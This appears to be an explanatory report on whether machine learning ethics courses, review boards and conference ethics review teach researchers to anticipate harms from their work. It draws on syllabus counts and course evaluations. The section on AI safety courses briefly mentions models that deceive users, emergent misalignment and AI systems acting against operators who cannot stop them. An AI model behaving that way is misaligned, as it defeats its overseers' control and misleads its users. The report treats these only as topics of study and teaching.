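# Whether machine learning training and peer review teach researchers to anticipate harms from their work

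## How can one tell whether researchers have learned to anticipate harm?

Machine learning builds computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Research in the field has led to translation software and chatbots, and also to forged video and cheap surveillance. Since 2018, universities, funders and conferences have tried to make researchers think about the harm their work could cause. Universities teach ethics to computing students, some funders attach conditions to grants, and large conferences ask authors to write about the consequences of their work. These institutions hope researchers will learn to foresee harm and act on what they foresee. It is hard to tell whether researchers do, partly because most of these measures apply at only one point in a project, and partly because "learning to anticipate" can mean several things.

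### From idea to published paper

A typical project begins with money from a grant or a company and an idea, often one that a doctoral student and a supervisor work out together. The team chooses or collects data, trains models on it, runs experiments that compare the results with earlier work, and then writes a paper. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. One of the largest conferences is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

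Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline. A few technical reviewers, who are ordinary researchers, judge the science in each paper. The authors respond in a short rebuttal, and senior reviewers decide whether to accept the paper. If it is rejected, the authors usually revise it and submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers start afresh. Many teams also post their papers publicly before review, so a harmful method can be in circulation by the time anyone objects.

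| Stage | What can still change | Measure that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | Which questions seem worth asking | Courses |
| Idea and funding | Question, partners, plan for data | Grant conditions |
| Data collection | Consent, privacy, who is in the data | Institutional review board, if the team studies people |
| Experiments | Model, evaluation | Usually none |
| Submission | Text, release of code and model | Broader impact statement, paper checklist |
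| Reviews and rebuttal | Text, sometimes extra experiments | Ethics flag, ethics review |
| Decision | Final text, release | Conditions on acceptance |
| Resubmission | In principle anything | The next conference's rules |

A broader impact statement is a passage in a paper describing the good and bad effects the work could have on society. A paper checklist is a form on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about method, ethics and impact. An ethics flag is a box that a reviewer ticks if a paper may raise an ethical problem. An ethics review is a separate assessment of a flagged paper by people the conference recruits to do it.

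Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared ethics requirements for researchers by scope and timing. Review boards act early but focus on a study's direct effects on its participants. Funders also act early and ask about effects on society, but mostly about benefits. The impact statement that NeurIPS required in 2020 covered harms to society from nearly all research, but researchers wrote it after finishing the project. None of the arrangements they compared combined early timing, broad scope and a concern with harm.

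For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities. The interviewees thought researchers should consider consequences from the time they define a problem, but in practice they did so when a grant application, review board or conference required it. One said that ethics statements lead people to think about consequences while writing, not "when they are designing studies".

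### Unintended and unanticipated

People usually call these harms "unintended consequences", which blurs a distinction that matters for teaching. An unintended consequence is one that the actor did not aim at but may have foreseen. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about *unanticipated* consequences, which the actor did not foresee. He gave several reasons why people fail to foresee them, including that they lack knowledge, misjudge the situation, or want one result so badly that they stop considering any other, which he called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

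Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object that common usage has merged "unintended" with "unanticipated", so that "unintended" now suggests nobody could have known. In their example, a woman tells a colleague who is enthusiastic about computerised traffic control that her worries include surveillance and hacking. He replies that there are always unintended consequences, and the conversation ends, even though her warning means he can no longer call those consequences unanticipated.

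One of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed supplies a case from computing. This person had worked on a computer vision project, that is, on software that interprets images, and the project ended up making it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had neither anticipated this nor reacted to it, and had made peace with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". If the team knew the sponsor's interest at the outset, surveillance was a foreseeable use whether or not anyone on the team wanted it. (For the sponsor it may have been the point.)

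Merton's first two obstacles are failures of knowledge or judgement, which courses and reviewers might repair. The third is a matter of incentives, which can still affect researchers who know ethics well. A lesson on surveillance could therefore help a team that had never thought of it, but would do little for a team that had thought of it and needed the money. The fair standard for anticipation is whether researchers see harms that a person with the relevant knowledge could have seen at the time. Failing to predict a harm that nobody could have predicted is not evidence about their training.

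### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities already had ethics committees before 2018. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) protects the people researchers study. As of June 2026, the governing regulation, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), defined a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

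Much machine learning research involves no human subjects. A team that trains an image generator on an anonymised public dataset, for example, does not interact with or identify anyone. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that institutional review boards (IRBs) such as Stanford's do not regard the study of an algorithm as human subjects research, and that most AI research at Stanford went ahead without IRB review.

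A second limit applies to research with human subjects. Under the regulation, an IRB should not count the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. The scope of that exclusion is open to interpretation. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the US health department's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP), bases the scope on causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm follows from the research itself. It gives the example of an imagined study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. In the committee's view, an IRB may consider the risk that the study directly stigmatises families, but not the risk that it leads, through later policy, to more police surveillance of such families.

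SACHRP wanted IRBs to do more for bystanders and communities, and it conceded that research on non-identifiable data can harm whole groups without coming before any IRB. It left that problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors. On its reading, an IRB could ask whether the volunteers in a face recognition study had consented to the use of their photographs, but considering what a police force might do with the finished system would fall to others.

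Not every researcher knows the limits of IRB review. Several of those who spoke to Do and colleagues relied on their IRB application to catch harmful consequences, and one believed that the committee "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects". Others understood the limits well. The mistaken belief gives even a conscientious researcher a reason to stop looking for harms.

### The 2018 proposal

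In 2018 a group of computing researchers proposed that peer reviewers should require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". The proposal appeared in a blog post for the Future of Computing Academy, part of the professional society ACM, and the text is now available as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). Since papers already advertised their benefits, the rule meant in practice that reviewers would insist that they discuss harms too.

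Hecht and colleagues argued partly on grounds of intellectual honesty, comparing a field that reports only the benefits of its inventions to a medical profession that writes up treatments and leaves out the side effects. They also argued that reviewers control publication, so their demands reach researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics workshop. They expected researchers who had to account for harm to start designing technology that causes less of it, to support policies that limit the damage, and to read more social science. For instance, someone who builds a platform for online piecework would have to discuss very low pay, and might then look for a design that does not depend on it.

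They worked out the details with some care:

- Authors should support claims about impact with evidence, such as earlier research or reputable journalism.
- As a first, lenient test of what is "reasonable", a paper should address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage.
- Reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals that look harmful on balance.
- A conference should still publish a sound paper that does more harm than good, but should reject one that misrepresents its effects.
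- A researcher who keeps choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure.

The last item is easy to overlook, and it would probably have had the sharpest effect on what people chose to study.

Hecht and colleagues disputed the objection that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They argued that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, had been obvious for years. This is a good answer to authors who claim benefits, but a weaker one to a theorist who claims none. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, and argued that even this would improve on papers that almost never mentioned harm. That is true if the aim is to get harm mentioned, but a pasted paragraph may do nothing to improve the research.

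They presented the central claim, that the change would make researchers think harder, as a hypothesis. An earlier experiment by Owen and Goldberg, which Prunkl and colleagues recount, gave some reason to doubt it. Nanoscience researchers applying for British grants had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews applicants described feeling "out of their depth", so the requirement alone had not made them able to assess these risks. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

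Bernstein and colleagues, who built a Stanford review that researchers must complete before certain grants are released, object that a team has long since settled its data, model and evaluation by the time it submits a paper. The proposal could still work if researchers who expect questions at the end of their next project start that project differently. But that effect would appear in later work, so a study of the statements themselves would miss it.

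### Four outcomes

Suppose a doctoral student builds a model that can work out from a single photograph where it was taken. The model is dual-use, meaning that it was made for a good purpose but can also serve a harmful one. It can help a journalist check whether a war photograph is genuine, but also help a stalker find the street where someone lives.

A researcher *knows* about risks if she can identify the stalker's use of the model, explain how it would help him, and reason the same way about a project she has never seen. She may know all this and still leave it out of her paper, because space is short and she fears that a reviewer will penalize her for mentioning it.

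A researcher has *written* about risks if her paper describes them. For example, she might add a paragraph on stalking that the reviewers pass over and that is published unchanged. She could also have copied the paragraph from a labmate, in which case it is at best evidence of the labmate's thinking.

*Revising* the paper means altering it in response to a concern. An ethics reviewer objects, so the researcher deletes a sentence that called the tool safe for general use and lengthens the limitations section. This is a framing change, because it alters the claims, limitations or discussion but leaves the methods and procedures as they were. Anyone can still download the model and use it to find the street.

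*Changing the research* means changing a project's question, data, model, evaluation, consent, access or release. A researcher whose model infers locations could limit its answers to the nearest city, or give access only to vetted newsrooms. She might do this in the first month because of something she heard in a course, and never write down why. Anyone who judged her by her impact statement would wrongly conclude that the course had failed.

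### What would count as evidence

Each outcome requires different evidence. To show that a course improved knowledge, an evaluator can give students unfamiliar cases before and after it and have the answers marked by people who do not know when each was written. Readers can judge writing from the papers themselves if they distinguish specific harms from stock phrases. Assessing revision requires comparing the submitted and final versions and reading the reviews, since authors change papers for many reasons. Changes to the research itself are the hardest to document because they require proposals, protocols, dataset versions or release decisions from before and after the intervention. There may also be no record when researchers decide not to start a harmful project, which would be the clearest success.

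For that reason, many studies fall back on self-report, meaning what people say about their own learning or behaviour. Do and colleagues show both its use and its weakness. Eighteen of their 20 interviewees recalled unintended consequences of their own work, and 13 described how the experience had affected later decisions. Three had abandoned a project or an idea, which an outsider could hardly have discovered without asking. But these accounts rest on memory, and the interviewees were generally responding to trouble that had already arisen, not anticipating it. All 20 also said that considering consequences was important, but none did so proactively, a gap that a questionnaire only about attitudes would have missed.

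Self-report can err in the other direction too. A researcher whose habits changed slowly may give a course no credit for it.

The other common weakness is the lack of a comparison group: similar people or papers that did not receive the measure. Public argument about AI has grown so much since 2018 that researchers would probably have written more about harm without any new rule. Imagine that the share of papers discussing misuse rises from 20% to 50% at a conference that starts to require statements, and from 20% to 40% at a similar conference that does not. The best estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between the two changes:

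(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 percentage points

A study of the first conference alone would have reported 30. Even the smaller figure is correct only if the two conferences would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A poorly chosen comparison also causes errors. Students who pick an ethics elective may care more to begin with, and papers that reviewers flag have more problems to fix than the average paper. Random assignment of people or papers would solve most of this, but it is impossible when a conference imposes a rule on every author in the same year.

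A study also needs enough projects to detect an effect. Suppose one project in ten would change for ethical reasons anyway, and a measure doubles the share to two in ten. A study would need roughly 200 projects with the measure and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 projects in each group, it would usually miss the doubling, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be almost no evidence that the measure doesn't work.

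## How much ethics and risk do graduate machine learning courses contain?

Courses can reach researchers before they have a project to defend, but few technical courses mention harm in their published descriptions. In the most relevant count, from 2019, about 12% of technical courses in AI, machine learning and data science at leading American universities mentioned any ethical topic. That count combines courses at all levels, with no separate figure for graduate courses, and later studies only partly fill this gap.

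### What a syllabus can show

Researchers who want to know what universities teach usually read syllabi, which list a course's topics, readings and assignments, because sitting in on hundreds of courses would be impractical. A syllabus is good evidence of what an instructor planned and thought worth announcing, but not of how long the class spent on a topic or what students learned from it.

A syllabus doesn't reliably show how much ethics a machine learning course contains. If it lists "fairness and privacy" for the final week, students may get a full lecture on the topic, or ten minutes at the end of one that overran. Another instructor may spend an hour on police surveillance while teaching face recognition and never list it. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) acknowledge this limit of their own data in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, noting that the absence of ethics from a syllabus shows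 only that the instructor did not make it an explicit part of the course. Doctoral students also learn from supervisors and lab meetings, which have no syllabus.

The syllabi that researchers can find may also be unrepresentative. An instructor who has built a course on AI ethics, for example, has more reason to post the syllabus online than one who has taught optimisation for years.

### Ethics inside technical courses

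The 12% figure comes from Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*. According to Garrett and colleagues, the study covered all 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 computer science departments that *U.S. News and World Report* ranked highest. The descriptions or syllabi of 36 courses mentioned an ethical topic such as privacy, fairness or bias, but some of those courses were about ethics. If all the ethics courses are among the 36, the 12% figure implies that roughly 20 of about 170 technical courses mentioned ethics. Saltz and colleagues counted doubtful cases as mentions, so 12% is a high estimate of how many courses listed the subject, though more may have covered it without listing it.

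Garrett and colleagues looked more closely at 20 technical courses that did mention ethics, from 12 American universities. Two researchers read the material, drew up a shared list of themes and applied it to every course. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. Three courses covered differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn from a model about any one person in its training data.

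One course mentioned ethics on the first day, but most covered it only in the last two classes, and one listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows". By the last two classes, a student with a term project has normally chosen the data and trained the model, so the lesson comes about as late in the project as a broader impact statement does.

One old explanation for why so few technical courses include ethics is that it doesn't belong there. In her slides *AI Ethics for All*, Fiesler, who worked on both American studies, reproduces a 1997 letter to a computing magazine arguing that "discussing the social and ethical impact of computing is not doing computer science". Fiesler replies that students should learn ethics as part of technical practice, and that teaching it in technical classes reaches everyone who takes them. A separate course has an expert teacher and more room for theory, but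 an elective reaches only the students who choose it. She also lists practical obstacles: instructors already have too much material, some don't control their curriculum, and some doubt that they know enough to teach ethics.

The largest recent count comes from India. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, gathered 3,395 computing syllabi from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions, as they stood in June 2025. They searched both for explicit mentions of AI ethics and for related aims, such as understanding algorithmic bias, among the stated learning outcomes. Only 75 syllabi, or 2.21%, had substantive content on AI ethics. "Substantive" was not a high bar:

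- About 45 of the 75 courses gave the subject a single session.
- About 15 gave it two sessions.
- About 10 gave it a week, meaning three to five sessions.
- About 5 were entirely about AI ethics.

The 2.21% and the American 12% have different denominators, so they don't show that Indian universities teach a fifth as much ethics. Saltz and colleagues divided by courses on AI, machine learning and data science, whereas Mittal and colleagues divided by computing courses of every kind, many of which have no reason to discuss AI. Also, fewer than half of the 100 institutions had published their curricula. Where AI ethics appeared, it was usually one session inside a technical course, a finding that does not depend on the denominator. None of the 75 syllabi described an assessment specifically on ethics, and more than 90% listed no reading on it. One private institution offered a degree in AI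 and machine learning with no course that addressed AI ethics.

### Courses about AI ethics

Two further studies examined courses that researchers had picked because they dealt with ethics, so the results give some idea of what those courses cover but not of how common ethics teaching is.

Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, analysed 166 syllabi from 105 universities. Of these syllabi, 116 were for courses in North America. The researchers started from a public list that instructors had filled in themselves, kept the English-language syllabi that dealt with AI, and searched for more from regions that were poorly represented on the list. They then used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The algorithm is not given a list of harms to look for. It produced ten groups,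 five of which concerned course administration, with words like "grade" and "plagiarism". Experts named the other five media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

Javed and colleagues concluded that universities teach the subject in silos, with computer scientists learning to build systems, humanities and law students learning to govern them, and neither group seeing enough of the other's work. Their data support this better for law and the humanities than for computer science. Data security made up 45% of the content in the five law courses, and media and society made up 31% in humanities courses. But in the 71 computer science courses, every topic made up between 16% and 23%, close to an even split of 20% each. On this measure computing departments taught a fairly broad mixture, though word counts don't show whether students learned to connect the topics.

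Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, come closest to describing graduate teaching. They collected 24 American syllabi on fairness, ethics and related subjects, 18 of them for graduate courses, and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score each syllabus against 20 criteria and identify themes. Of the graduate courses, 10 focused on fairness, 8 on ethics, 5 on transparency and 4 on accountability. Graduate syllabi scored higher than undergraduate ones on most criteria, including varied class activities.

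These results need some caution. The model's first counts included more syllabi than existed, so Andrews and colleagues checked its counts by hand. They still give some inconsistent figures for undergraduate courses, reporting ethics as a focus of two of the six in one sentence and of 50% in another. Eight of the 24 syllabi also came from departments outside computer science, such as law and public policy, whose students may never train a model.

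The samples divide by level as follows.

| Study | Courses with ethics content | Undergraduate | Graduate | Open to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | 51 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Javed and colleagues | 166 | 94 | 49 | 23 |
| Mittal and colleagues | 75 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Andrews and colleagues | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

None of these rows gives the share of graduate machine learning courses that include ethics, because the rows don't include the number of graduate courses without it. The Indian sample had only four or five graduate courses with AI ethics content. That could mean graduate instructors neglect the subject, or that most of the 3,395 syllabi were for undergraduates.

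### Which harms students hear about

Garrett and colleagues reviewed the syllabi of 31 American AI ethics courses, along with those of technical courses. Among the ethics courses, 87% covered bias, 71% automation and robots, 55% law and policy, and 32% privacy. Common case studies included COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a Google product that labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Only one ethics course mentioned accessibility for disabled people, and none covered the environmental impact of computing.

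In the 75 Indian courses, by contrast, privacy, law and data governance was the most common topic, covered by 42%, while only 18% covered bias and fairness. So the familiar claim that AI ethics teaching is mostly about bias fits the American courses better than the Indian ones.

Misuse is harder to find in these counts. Garrett and colleagues found readings on autonomous weapons, propaganda and the harvesting of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but filed them under headings such as automation or privacy, which identify the subject but not how the harm comes about. A student can read about Cambridge Analytica as a privacy scandal without practising the question a researcher needs to ask, which is who else could use this method and for what.

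General ethics courses give little space to catastrophic risk or to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. About a quarter of the American ethics courses had a topic on the future of AI, which covered the future of jobs as well as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some courses discussed AI as a threat to human existence under philosophy. Neither loss of control nor catastrophic risk was among the common topics in the technical courses. In India, 12 of the 75 courses (16%) covered "AI safety and robustness", which included systems' reliability and resistance to attack as well as newer risks from language models. Eight courses covered concerns specific to generative AI, including misinformation and systems whose values differ from their users'. The American syllabi date from before ChatGPT, and instructors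 may well have changed them since.

A more recent but much smaller study is consistent with this. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) mapped six courses in depth. The harms it lists are bias, privacy risks, misinformation, surveillance, job losses and gaps in accountability. It also examined whether each course traced a harm to a decision about data, model, design or evaluation. Courses with more algorithmic content usually explained better how harms arise, but gave less attention to governance and the setting in which people use a system. Courses with more social criticism often described a harm at length without explaining how the technology produced it. Researchers who want to prevent a harm need to know the mechanism that produces it, since they can change that mechanism.

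Programmes that include ethics can also leave out skills needed to anticipate harm. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) examined 36 American programmes in health AI, including degrees, certificates and single courses. Of these, 29 included ethics, but only 8 taught data provenance, roughly where a dataset comes from and what its limits are. None of the seven master's degrees taught it. A medical model that works badly for patients missing from its training data is among the most predictable harms in the field, and a student could finish most of these programmes without learning how to check for it. There is also little agreement about what skills an ethics course should teach. *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (2022) compared 503 descriptions and syllabi of courses on AI, ethics and society and found minimal overlap.

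### Who has to take an ethics course

For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American universities and analysed every AI degree programme with complete published requirements. As of April 2026, more than a third of 66 undergraduate AI majors required a course in AI ethics, as did just under a quarter of 87 AI minors. Most students on these programmes could graduate without taking one, although some will have met the subject in other courses.

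That survey doesn't cover study beyond the bachelor's degree, and the syllabus studies counted courses without recording which ones doctoral students must take, so they don't show how many doctoral programmes in machine learning require any ethics teaching. Undergraduate requirements are a poor substitute for this information, because some doctoral students studied mathematics or physics, or attended universities abroad.

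### Courses on AI safety

Courses on AI safety concentrate on the risks that general ethics courses tend to leave out. Harvard ran its first AI safety course in autumn 2025. Harvard (2025) described it as a graduate-level course on the alignment and safety of AI, with some attention to effects on society. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant describes the coursework. To get in, students had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Midway through the course, they recreated one of five safety papers with a small variation of their own. For the final project, they wrote a five-to-ten-page paper in the NeurIPS style and presented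 a poster. Staff judged the more open-ended projects partly on their "theory of change", an account of how the work would do some good.

The interest form drew 274 responses, and Harvard's course evaluation (2025) gives a class size of 65. Staff chose students by their first assignment, background and interest, so those admitted already cared about the subject and could do the technical work. They also practised a slightly different skill from the one conferences ask for. A student may become expert at testing whether a language model deceives its users and still not ask who might misuse her own next dataset.

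Princeton University also offered *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar on the safety risks of modern AI systems and whether current safeguards are sufficient. Participants in *Call for suggestions*, an online discussion about planning an AI safety course, mentioned similar courses at Toronto and Stanford and an earlier one at Princeton. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course that starts with the foundations of machine learning and ends with a project in which students evaluate a risk and plan how to reduce it.

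These examples show that such teaching exists at leading universities, but not how common it is, and any count would depend heavily on the definition used. Stanford's list of its AI safety courses includes feedback control, robot autonomy and navigation for autonomous vehicles. These are serious safety subjects, since an aircraft or car that loses track of its position can kill people, but they have little to do with how a stranger might misuse a published model. A university could report many safety courses while few of its machine learning students practised anticipating harm from research.

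### Reviewing a paper with the ethics removed

One University of Washington assignment trains almost exactly the skill of anticipating harms from research. In spring 2023, students in a course there played the role of ethics reviewers for NeurIPS. The university's *Ethics Review Assignment* lists three purposes: to give students practice in thinking about the ethics of machine learning work, to let them see what they and others tend to miss, and to "train you as a qualified ethics reviewer!"

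Students first read the 2021 NeurIPS ethics guidelines and a blog post explaining them. They could also read a retrospective on that year's ethics reviewing. Each student then picked one of five published machine learning papers to review. The instructors had blanked out every passage about ethical concerns, and students had to review the paper as though those passages did not exist. They could not look the paper up or choose one they had read before.

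The instructions included suggested questions about what harm the work could do to society, how someone might reduce it, and whether the paper discusses any such measures. Other suggested questions were whether the researchers met ethical standards in carrying out the work and whether the paper gives enough information to tell. Students wrote about 300 words, or more if the paper raised many issues, and the instructors graded them on how carefully they considered the issues relevant to that paper. Students had as models real ethics reviews of two papers, one on identifying people from their teeth and one on learning from large networks, along with the authors' replies.

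Once students had submitted their reviews, they could read their classmates' reviews of the same paper. After the deadline, the instructors posted the official NeurIPS reviews for comparison. This feedback is useful because it shows students which harms they missed and how someone else spotted them. The official reviews are also judgements, though, so a student who raised a concern missing from them might have been right.

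The exercise has two limits as preparation for research. Students knew they were looking for ethical problems, whereas a researcher choosing a dataset has to think to look for them. The papers were also already finished, so students could suggest safeguards but couldn't practice choosing a different question or collecting different data. An instructor could measure learning by setting the exercise in the first and last weeks of the course, with different papers each time.

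## Does ethics teaching change what students notice and do?

Ethics teaching has slightly improved how well computing students explain ethical problems, and has raised their self-reported confidence in handling them somewhat more. Experiments on a different subject, the ethics of eating meat, show that a single lesson can also change what students do. No published study appears to have tested whether ethics teaching changes the research that machine learning students later choose.

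### Noticing problems

In spring 2024, a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder gave students the same ethical cases in its first and last weeks. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes how the course included ethics in ordinary technical assignments. In one homework, students predicted breast cancer survival and discussed how well the model would work in real hospitals and for different demographic groups. In another, they predicted how employable people seemed from recordings of job interviews, then discussed what would happen if companies hired that way. For the final project, teams built a model that detects depression from speech, checked how much private information it leaked, and tried algorithms for reducing bias. The course also had lectures on fairness and explainability (methods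 for showing why a model gave a particular output).

In the survey, students read descriptions of three AI systems and wrote what concerns they would have as reviewers. One system estimated lung damage from COVID-19, one used audio from people's phones to detect signs of depression, and one chose ten job candidates based on their CVs. The researchers sorted the answers into seven themes, such as privacy and human oversight, and scored the depth of each from 0 to 3. A student who wrote only that privacy was a concern got 1, and one who analysed a trade-off, for example between accuracy and privacy, got 3.

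Students explained the problems they raised a little better, with average depth rising from 1.40 to 1.60. Among the 33 students who answered both surveys, the average gain was 0.29, which is statistically significant (p = 0.016). But students raised hardly any more problems, with the average number of themes going from 1.69 to 1.74. The number of themes matters at least as much for anticipating harm, because a researcher has to see a problem before she can explain it.

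Even the gain in depth is uncertain. The survey was a poor test of whether students could reason about something new, because two of its three cases closely resembled coursework. Students had just spent weeks on depression in speech and had done a homework on hiring. The study had no comparison group, and Jayapal and colleagues couldn't tell whether students had used AI to write their answers. The paper also mentions no attempt to hide from the scorers which answers came from the end of the course. The scorers agreed only about half the time on how deeply students had discussed fairness, so the researchers dropped that theme from the analysis, although the course had a whole lecture on it.

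*Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses*, the 2019 source for the count of American technical courses, also describes a simpler method, giving students a list of ethical questions to ask about a machine learning project. In a pilot with 85 students, the list helped them identify and describe ethical considerations in their own projects. This is closer to a researcher's situation than judging somebody else's invented system, but students who are given a list have less to notice on their own.

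### Attitudes and confidence

Most evaluations measure attitudes, which are easier to collect than essays and much easier to score. The Colorado students also rated 28 statements about AI ethics on a scale from −3 to +3, and their ratings did not change significantly over the course. Ratings for statements about considering ethics during design started at 2.49, which left little room to rise. The ratings also had almost no correlation with the depth of the students' essays (between −0.12 and +0.12 for the four groups of statements), so they were nearly useless for predicting how well a student could analyse an ethical problem.

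Unchanged attitudes can even be a good result. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, used surveys that followed students at four American colleges and argued that their interest in public welfare may decline during an engineering degree. If concern normally falls, a course that keeps it level has helped, though the normal fall over a single semester would probably be small. A study would need a comparison group to show whether the course prevented a decline.

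Several universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Toronto and Northeastern, teach ethics through short modules within technical courses. Philosophers or mixed teams usually lead these modules. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, is the most informative evaluation. It studied modules in five computing courses at Northeastern in autumn 2021. The courses were mainly for undergraduates and included artificial intelligence and machine learning.

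The module in the AI course took two 100-minute classes. In the first, students discussed how a self-driving car should choose between victims and learned to identify who a technology affects and where their interests conflict. In the second, small groups looked at real systems, such as facial recognition, worked out where bias could enter and predicted the harm it would do. For homework, each student had to analyse one AI application, including the worst that could happen if it became widely used. The assignment took about an hour and was good practice in anticipating harm.

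Kopec and colleagues published their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both before and after. They rated these statements, shortened here, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral side of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
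| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before I enrolled, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

The last statement is a check. It concerns the past, so no module could have changed whether it was true, yet agreement with it rose exactly as much as agreement that designers should consider the moral side of each choice. Some of the change in the table is therefore noise or students' tendency to answer more positively the second time. When the researchers compared the other changes with this one, only those for the first and third statements remained significant.

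Students were more enthusiastic when asked directly. They agreed that the module had improved their ability to notice ethical implications (4.13 out of 5) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). They didn't agree that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't simply praising everything about the module. But they could still have sincerely overestimated their ability to notice ethical implications. Marking the homework would have tested that ability more directly, but Kopec and colleagues note that Northeastern lacks the philosophy doctoral students who could do this cheaply. The final surveys also closed within two weeks of the last session, too soon to show whether any effects lasted.

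Kopec and colleagues also used their results to dispute advice from Harvard's team, which had called it crucial for computing faculty to help design and teach the modules and had recommended funding postdoctoral staff. Northeastern ran its modules with two permanent teachers, each of whom spent the equivalent of one course per semester on them. The results show that a cheaper programme can run and that students like it, but not that it teaches as much, because the study had no Harvard-style modules for comparison.

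The University of Toronto has published three evaluations of its modules, which the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises. In the first (2022), students in an early programming course reported significantly more interest in ethics, and more confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues, after two modules. The second (2023) compared different amounts of exposure and suggested that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to keep attitudes and confidence up. That number may not be enough to build skill, since confidence can level off long before ability does.

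### Reading a code of ethics

Asking people to read a code of ethics is about the simplest ethics training there is. The ACM, the professional society whose Future of Computing Academy produced the 2018 proposal on peer review, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code serves that purpose.

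In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine starting work as a company's lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and they saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure. Seven of the situations came from programmers' questions on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

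The code made no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter. In the situation about user data, for instance, 8 of the 29 students with the code (28%) and 15 of the 34 without it (44%) picked the first of the two actions. A real gap that wide would matter, but this one could be due to chance.

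The researchers had kept the Volkswagen situation partly to test whether knowing about such scandals changes decisions, and this result was more hopeful. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of notorious decisions may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. They may be right, but students who follow such news could differ from the rest in other ways, and knowing how the Volkswagen scandal ended may not help them with other decisions.

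The experiment is a reason to doubt that circulating a code of ethics in research training will change what people decide. It is weaker evidence about whether people learn to anticipate harms, because the experimenters described each dilemma and gave participants two options for responding. Participants also reported what they would do rather than what they had done.

*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes a seven-week elective at the University of Michigan, first taught in autumn 2024, that tried to teach engineering students to act on the harms they notice. Students wrote opinion articles about harmful technology and planned how they would blow the whistle in several cases. Sixteen students took the course, 11 of them master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. By the end, they worried significantly more about technology's effect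 on Americans' privacy and security, and some described a stronger sense of responsibility in written reflections.

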